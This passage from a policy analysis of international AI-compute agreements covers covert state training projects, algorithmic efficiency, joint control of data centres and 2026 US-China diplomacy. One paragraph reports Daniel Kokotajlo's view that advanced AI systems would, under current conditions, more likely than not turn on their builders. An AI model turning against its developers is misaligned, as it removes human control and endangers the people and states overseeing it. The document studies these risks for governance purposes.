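Better algorithms let a hidden project do more with the same chips. EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* gives Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8-fold increase a year, close to the tripling that RAND reports. The table applies the eight-month doubling to the run that takes 100 days on 10 per cent of the world's compute. The shares are of the world total when the agreement begins, and the project starts its run after some years of progress.

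| Share hidden | No progress | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 667 days | 236 days | 83 days | 29 days |
| 0.5% | 2,000 days | 707 days | 250 days | 88 days |
| 0.1% | 10,000 days | 3,536 days | 1,250 days | 442 days |

After two years, a state that had hidden 1.5 per cent of the world's chips could complete the run faster than the original developer could have with nearly seven times as many chips. The run would take 203 days if efficiency doubled every 14 months instead, and 24 days at the fastest rate in the range.

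Progress would probably be slower under an agreement, because it depends partly on large experiments. *Plan A* deliberately improves legal AI mainly by adding chips, which are easier than ideas to keep away from hidden projects. But the plan also makes research public. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that full publication of training code and algorithms would let hidden projects use about 38 per cent of all progress. This would fall to 24 per cent if a small, isolated group of auditors filtered what was released, and to 7 per cent under near-total secrecy.

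However, secrecy also withholds information relevant to safety. The same estimates put the outside world's share of that information at 90 per cent under full publication, 40 per cent with filtering and zero under near-total secrecy. Partners who hid their methods well enough to keep secret projects from using them would therefore have little outside advice when deciding on dangerous workloads.

A single discovery could matter more than the average trend. In the continual learning dispute described earlier, *AI 2040* says that the Chinese company's breakthrough would be "a huge gift" to any covert projects. Banning the method at legal data centres would not stop covert projects from using it. Astral Codex Ten warns that once university-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, agreements between states that do not trust each other become impossible, because anyone might have a few scattered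 supercomputers.

In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed limiting the spread of research and having the United States and China station officials in each other's laboratories. Another pointed out that if someone then discovered an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it and each could run it secretly. The agreement would then hold only if both were too afraid of the result to run it. A jointly run laboratory has the same problem, because both partners' engineers would learn the algorithm and neither would need the shared chips to use it.

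Such an algorithm may not exist. A third commenter estimates that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would make most discoveries useless to a small cluster. Forethought suggests encouraging compute-heavy methods, and designing legal software and chips together so that the software runs badly on other chips. Both measures would slow a hidden project, but a state could still look for methods that suit its own chips.

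### When AI does the research

AI systems that do research could shorten the decade further. A hidden project with ten years of work left at its initial pace would finish in 5.7 years if its AI systems raised that pace by 20 per cent a year, and in three years if they doubled it each year. The AI Futures Project's estimate may already allow for some of this, so these figures show only how sensitive the estimate is to steady acceleration.

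A stolen model would give the project a head start. At the rate used for the smuggled trillion-parameter model, 50,000 H100s could run half a million copies of it. If the project had 500,000 chips, 450,000 would be left for experiments. But the copies, working as AI researchers, might soon have far more ideas than those chips could test, so having half a million of them would not by itself make the project half a million times faster.

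Faster work also gives other states less time to discover a hidden project. If they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding it within ten years, but only 27 per cent within three. Shortening the work therefore brings the defector's reward sooner and makes failure less likely.

The AI Futures Project says its team disagreed about covert projects while writing the plan and remains substantially uncertain about them. It also says the plan depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing whether they can prevent the theft of weights. If they cannot, a covert project with hidden chips could start with the best legal model instead of training its own.

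### Time and warning

Delaying a defector can be valuable even if the agreement eventually fails. A state that seized a shared facility and found a flaw in its locks might finish a large training run in 12 days, whereas a state limited to hidden chips would probably need years. A secret project is harder to monitor, but it is also slower, and it cannot openly recruit researchers or order chips. The other partner can use those years to look for secret projects, and if it finds one, it can still respond with nearly all the world's chips.

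Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, defends an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, but neither would have to accept a limit. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but still useful because it makes surprise less harmful. The agreement makes most sense if neither side expects a short lead to become permanent. If the leader expects a decisive and lasting advantage, warning the other side would only weaken its own position.

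Joint control gives the same warning and adds delay, but that condition still applies. With a prize of 400 and a penalty of 60, Norland will defect if it believes it has even a 16 per cent chance of success. Early warning deters Norland only if it reduces the chance below that level and Norland knows this.

How much hidden compute to accept is a political judgement that engineers cannot make for governments. Daley gives the example of the negotiations over a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so either number would have left some doubt, and each side had to judge how much it would accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind for which inspectors were most needed.

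Partners in an AI facility would have to make a similar judgement about the last 1.5 per cent of chips, and better detection would not necessarily settle it. Daley argues that improved AI analysis would find more violations but also reveal more secrets, while domestic opponents would use any remaining doubt to demand more inspection.

### Officials who explain the alarm away

Incentives may not restrain leaders who overestimate their chances of defecting successfully. Suppose that, compared with staying in the agreement, a state would gain 100 if defection succeeded and lose 60 if it failed. With a 30 per cent chance of success, the state should stay, because defecting has an expected loss of 12. But if advisers wrongly told the president that the chance was 50 per cent, the president would expect a gain of 20 and break the agreement.

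The essay that called compute destruction *Plan A*'s most elegant idea also applies this criticism to the officials who run the agreement. Penalties can make deliberate cheating unprofitable where inspectors have something to count, such as chips, but they cannot make an official interpret an ambiguous reading honestly. Someone has to decide whether missing compute is an accounting error or a secret project, and that person may have a career, a company or a policy to protect. In the plan's own examples of failure, the monitoring works, but the people responsible explain away its warnings. Regulators defer to the companies they oversee, and decision-makers approve risky systems because they want to believe in their own success.

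The essay proposes that officials commit themselves, before any crisis, to standards such as telling the truth when it is costly, taking responsibility for their decisions and repairing the harm they cause. This proposal is weaker than the essay's account of the problem, because nobody can verify a promise to be honest, and a government willing to break a treaty would be unlikely to keep a pledge about its officials' conduct. Such standards might still help an honest inspector whose superiors wanted a reassuring report, especially if the rules protected inspectors who refused to write one.

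The partners could also make an alarm harder to ignore. If permission to run the chips lapsed automatically after an unexplained reading, an official would have to sign a statement that the reading was harmless before work could resume. In a joint facility, an official from the other state would also have to sign, and would usually have good reason to take the alarm seriously. This protection is weakest when both governments badly want the same model. Neither then gains by questioning the reading, so requiring two signatures is no more likely to stop a dangerous training run than requiring one.

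## What would bring the United States, China and others to join

Norland and Sudmark have so far been equal partners, each paying for half of the chips. The United States and China would start with very unequal stocks of chips, most of them owned by private companies. Before a shared facility could restrain either country, the two would have to agree on how much each contributes and what each gets in return.

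### Unequal stakes

Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, cites Epoch AI estimates that about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute is in the United States and 15 per cent is in China. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. Worldwide, companies and governments will spend almost $1 trillion on data centres.

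Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, China, with computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s. It is smaller than the imaginary one on Norland's coast, though Epoch AI projects that it will grow to about 141,000 H100 equivalents by early 2028. The Chinese site cost $6.4 billion, an amount America's biggest technology companies are spending on clusters about every three and a half days.

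China's chip makers are unlikely to close the gap soon. AI chips need specialised fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's usable supply is 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and will be 11 times as large in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of that memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios for each year puts the total computing power of Huawei's output at about half a per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028.

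A fair contribution is hard to define when stocks are this unequal. The table compares three rules for how much compute the two countries place under joint control, starting from shares of 70 and 15 per cent of the world's total.

| Rule | US puts in | China puts in | US keeps | China keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal contributions | 15 | 15 | 55 | 0 |
| Half of each stock | 35 | 7.5 | 35 | 7.5 |
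| Equal amounts kept outside | 60 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Equal contributions would bind China completely but leave the United States free to use more than half of the world's compute as it liked. If each country contributed half its compute, the United States would keep its lead outside the facility. Only the last rule would leave the two countries equally able to race, but it would require the United States to supply 12 times as many chips as China for the same right to start and stop workloads.

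A deal that preserved the American lead would be easier to defend in Washington, but Friedman argues that Beijing would see it less as arms control than as containment enforced by technology. American export controls already limit which chips China can buy. A treaty fixing the ratio at 70 to 15 would require China's leaders to formally accept a gap that those controls help maintain.

### Is there a split that both would accept?

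Friedman accuses *Plan A* of avoiding this problem by giving China most of what it would want: access to American algorithms, time for its companies to catch up and eventually a place near the frontier. Those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. Friedman argues that better verification would not help, because it can show whether a state is keeping a bargain but cannot make a state accept a division of the benefits that it finds unacceptable.

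An example with invented numbers shows how far this objection holds. Suppose advanced AI is worth 100 in total, and the winner of a race would get all of it. Washington puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent. If each country loses 10 by racing, counting the danger of war and of losing control of the AI, a race is worth 70 to Washington, and it will refuse any deal that gives it less. If Beijing agrees that its own chance is only 20 per cent, it will accept anything above 10, so many divisions would suit both. But if Beijing thinks its chance is 50 per cent, it will demand at least 40. The two demands then add up to 110, so no division of the 100 can meet both. The next table uses the same conflicting estimates with a larger loss from racing.

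| Cost of racing to each country | Least the US accepts | Least China accepts | American shares that suit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 40 | None |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 60 to 70 |
| 30 | 50 | 20 | 50 to 80 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 40 to 90 |

Inspection does not change the cost of racing, so Friedman is right on this point. Verification assures each side that it will receive the share it agreed to. It might also help indirectly, because counting each country's chips could bring the two governments' estimates of who would win closer together. Fear of the race itself does more to make a deal acceptable, because once both governments put the cost of racing at 30, even an equal split becomes acceptable to the country that is ahead.

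Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, relies on that fear. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he compares *Plan A* to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the case for restraint is stronger with AI, because a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to explode by accident, whereas advanced AI systems would, under current conditions, more likely than not turn on their builders. A country that is behind has another reason to sign, since it would probably lose without a deal and could get something close to a tie with one.

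Kokotajlo also considers a tie desirable in itself. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's four principles is to let several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. He argues that a president could use superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, to win political struggles at home, so Americans have their own reasons to want it spread widely. This argument may persuade Congress and voters, but it is less likely to persuade a president, who would have to agree to give up a power that he or she expected to hold.

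Friedman objects in a reply that *Plan A*'s answers to common questions treat the Chinese Communist Party as slow to grasp the importance of superintelligence and expect it to change its mind once the stakes are clear. Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to a shared system that exposed their research, constrained their military and weakened the Party's hold on power. In the table's terms, China's share would have to make up for what it lost by joining. If inspection and openness meant a loss of 25 for Beijing, it would want at least 45 even when a race would mean a loss of 30, and the range of American shares acceptable to both would shrink from 50–80 to 50–55.

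The split would also change over time. Under *Plan A*, American companies publish their methods and Chinese ones catch up, so the United States would weaken relative to China for as long as it kept the agreement. As Powell describes, a declining state has good reason to act before it weakens. A jointly controlled facility with a fixed division of chips would slow this shift but could not stop the engineers from learning each other's methods.

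Kokotajlo has since changed his mind about the order of events. He told Rodriguez and Cox that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argued that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. If he is right, the United States could begin alone without losing much of its lead. But China would then have less reason to make concessions in return for American restraint, since it would already be benefiting from some of that restraint.

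#### The odds

The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. Friedman reports that individual team members give the plan a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, and that the team's analysis puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 per cent. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5 to 20 per cent chance for *Plan A* "or something like it", and this looser wording may account for the higher figures.

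Together, these estimates imply a roughly 2 to 10 per cent chance that such a deal is reached and survives its first decade in good condition. They come from people who want the plan to succeed. They also concern a much larger agreement than one to share a single facility, which might be easier to reach.

### Companies, hosts and chip makers

*Plan A* expects an alarmed American president to reorganise the country's AI laboratories and data centres and commit the country to a ten-year agreement. Friedman points out that the laboratories and data centres are private property. Congress writes the laws and controls spending, courts would hear the companies' claims for compensation, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. China's government can direct companies and build quickly, but it is poorly suited to independent audits or honest disclosure of military work. Friedman argues that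 the scenario assumes each country has the strengths of both systems, and expects them to move from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years.

Data centre owners would lose a lot of money waiting for a rival government's signature. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that opening a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. At that rate, a 150-megawatt cluster like Norland's would lose over $2 million for each idle day. Companies would have less to fear if the veto covered only research chips, leaving them free to serve customers. Some might even welcome a limit that also applied to their competitors, because it would ease the race to outspend one another. But any company that expected to win that race would have reason to lobby against the limit.

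A neutral host would also need an incentive to join. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places for commercial data centres. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would drop to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Those countries are the most suitable hosts, but they can attract ordinary data centres that wouldn't draw the interest of two rival militaries. The host would also need US permission to obtain the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips for China, and according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the new rules cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers rent computing power. A facility that gave China half the control over American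 chips would presumably need an exemption.

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the chips, the memory and the machines that make them. Friedman quotes *AI 2040* as expecting worldwide participation to be "surprisingly easy", and replies that each of these governments would bargain over exemptions, access to the technology and security guarantees. Their consent is worth large concessions, because a state that can still buy new chips elsewhere has little need for a shared facility. A cap on production would also reduce their exports.

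Taiwan's government would want to be sure that nobody was trading concessions on Taiwan for concessions on AI safety. Taiwan's largest chip company is central to any limit on chip supply, and the American and Chinese leaders are negotiating over the island's status. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reports that Xi Jinping raised both AI safety and Taiwan at their meeting on 19 November, and that Donald Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

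### Coalitions without both leaders

If the United States and China will not join, other countries could start without them, as in the bridge powers' partnership described earlier. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy instead want the United States to lead a coalition of democracies that pools land, electricity, capital and its members' places in the supply chain.

Neither group would restrain a country that stayed outside it. The American-led coalition is meant to keep democracies ahead of China, but China would be under no obligation to slow down in response and might well speed up. The bridge powers have too little compute for their restraint to make much difference. According to *The Compute Coalition*, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses. Australia, Italy and South Korea have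 no publicly known large AI cluster in operation.

Middle powers have some influence over chip supply. If the four chip-making countries refused to sell to any state that rejected limits on training, they could restrain both the United States and China without owning any large data centres. Such a refusal would be hard to sustain, because all four have close security ties with the United States, and American companies design most of the chips that Taiwan makes. They are therefore more likely to put pressure on China than on the United States, and they already put pressure on China by taking part in export controls. A coalition of middle powers could still test joint control among its members, learn which voting rules work and have a working facility ready if the United States and China later decided to join.

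### Where diplomacy stands

No government is publicly known to have proposed joint control of frontier training compute. The 2026 talks have been about warnings, testing and principles.

In September, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Trump did not seem to be seeking a treaty. On 24 September, the day before the results of his summit with Xi came out, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China held the same position (Naharnet, *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

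The summit nevertheless produced agreements to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. (The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text says AI.) The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. Nearly two months later, official statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,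 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In early October he rejected calls to work with China on AI safety and announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large American technology companies, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports. One would expect this of the country that is ahead if it thought the dangers of racing were small.

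Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has led the talks for the United States, set out modest aims for November. The two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and keep humans in control of the technology. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a more specific agreement that neither country should launch a major military operation on an AI system's decision without a human involved. According to the Chinese foreign ministry, Xi called for coordination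 against security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but the ministry's account describes no particular safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes. On the same day, Trump repeated that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology.

A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions leaves both countries free to train whatever AI systems they like. It is also harder to check than a limit on training, because humans would make those decisions inside command posts that foreign inspectors will not enter.

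Officials who negotiate over AI, tariffs, chips and rare earths together can exchange concessions across these issues, so a country that gave up more compute might get something in return. But a trade dispute could then interrupt the AI talks too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who expect the new chip restrictions and the unfinished tariff deal to test relations. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

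China has meanwhile been building its own institution. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) says the organization is meant to promote cooperation and help poorer countries share in the benefits of AI, and mentions neither shared computers nor limits on training. China also wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In a body where each country had one vote, China could hope for many allies among developing countries, while the United States would lose the influence that its chips give it in direct talks.

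### Smaller first steps

Friedman sees some hope for cooperation and suggests starting with measures that each side could reverse. The two countries could tell each other about certain activities in advance, test models for the same catastrophic abilities, keep humans in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and allow limited visits to declared civilian clusters. They would also agree on withdrawal periods and on a third party to settle disputes, and pass laws at home that could outlast a change of leader.

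In exchange for some of this, Washington could conditionally relax its export controls. That could be a very large concession. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips, delivered in 2026, would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But nobody can take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre, so this concession fits Friedman's own test badly. It would become reversible only if the chips needed licences that expired. Delivering the chips in small instalments would limit the loss in the meantime. China also may not want the chips much. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few H200s while it tried to develop its own chips.

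A shared cluster for evaluations, like the trusted cluster that Heim proposed, would follow naturally from the plan to exchange testing methods. A small cluster could be enough. At Horinger's cost per unit of computing power, one equal to 1,000 H100s would cost about $80 million, roughly what America's largest technology companies spend on computing clusters in an hour. The partners could use H200s, which China can already buy under licence, so the United States would not have to share any technology it now withholds. Neither country's position in the AI race would depend on the cluster, so they would have little reason to argue over who gives up more.

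For the same reason, the cluster would not restrain anyone. It would be useful as practice for American and Chinese engineers, who would have to agree on a supplier, take sample chips apart, search each other's bags and sign the same piece of code. They would also find out how long the two governments take to approve a harmless test. If approval took several months, there would be little point in offering the governments a veto over a training run.
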